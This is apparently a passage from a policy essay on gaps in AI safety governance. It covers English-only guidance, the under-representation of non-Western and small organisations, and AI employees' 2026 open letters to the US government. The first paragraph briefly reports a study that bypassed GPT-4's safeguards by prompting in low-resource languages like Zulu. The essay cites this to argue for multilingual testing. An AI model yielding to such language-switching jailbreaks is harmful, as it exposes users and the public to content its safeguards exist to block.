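Boulanin and colleagues found that most of the guidance civil society groups offer on responsible AI is in English. This shuts out some researchers and can leave security flaws undiscovered. In one study they cite, researchers bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by writing to it in languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Newer models may resist this better, but an institute that tests only in English will not find out whether they do. A respondent from an international organisation told the Paris Peace Forum that tests built around English and richer countries "systematically under-measure risks elsewhere".

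The Partnership on AI's current partners include Code for Africa, Data Privacy Brazil, Wadhwani AI in India and Concordia AI in Beijing, but American and European organisations greatly outnumber them. GovAI runs its fellowships in London and Washington. Most donors to AI safety are also in the United States or Britain. The donor who described the five-month wait added that payments to organisations outside the United States were a bottleneck. A researcher in Nairobi may therefore have fewer grants to apply for and wait longer for the money. Even the European Commission complains that most independent testing of advanced models happens outside the EU.

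Small companies are missing because they rarely have anyone to send to a working group, and because joining PAI requires a yearly contribution. Yet the toxic molecule experiment suggests that they may need outside advice more than Google does. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that industry bodies write guidance for small firms. Institutes could also pay small firms and researchers from poorer countries for their time, which would probably raise attendance more than another open invitation.

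### Employees who write to the government

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller AI developers such as Thinking Machines published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200 by the next day. On 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324.

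The letter is more about the automation of AI research than about misuse, but it shows that people inside AI companies can address a government without an institute's help. They know more about unreleased models than anyone at GovAI or AI Now. But an official cannot tell from a signature what the signer has seen, and employees are seldom free to publish their company's test results, so the government would still need someone to check the evidence.

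The signatories were also not very independent of their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aims in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This support makes the government more likely to listen, but it also makes the letter weaker evidence of what employees think when they disagree with their managers.

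An earlier letter is better evidence of that. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the kind of Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Signing that letter probably took more courage than signing one that a chief executive had also signed.
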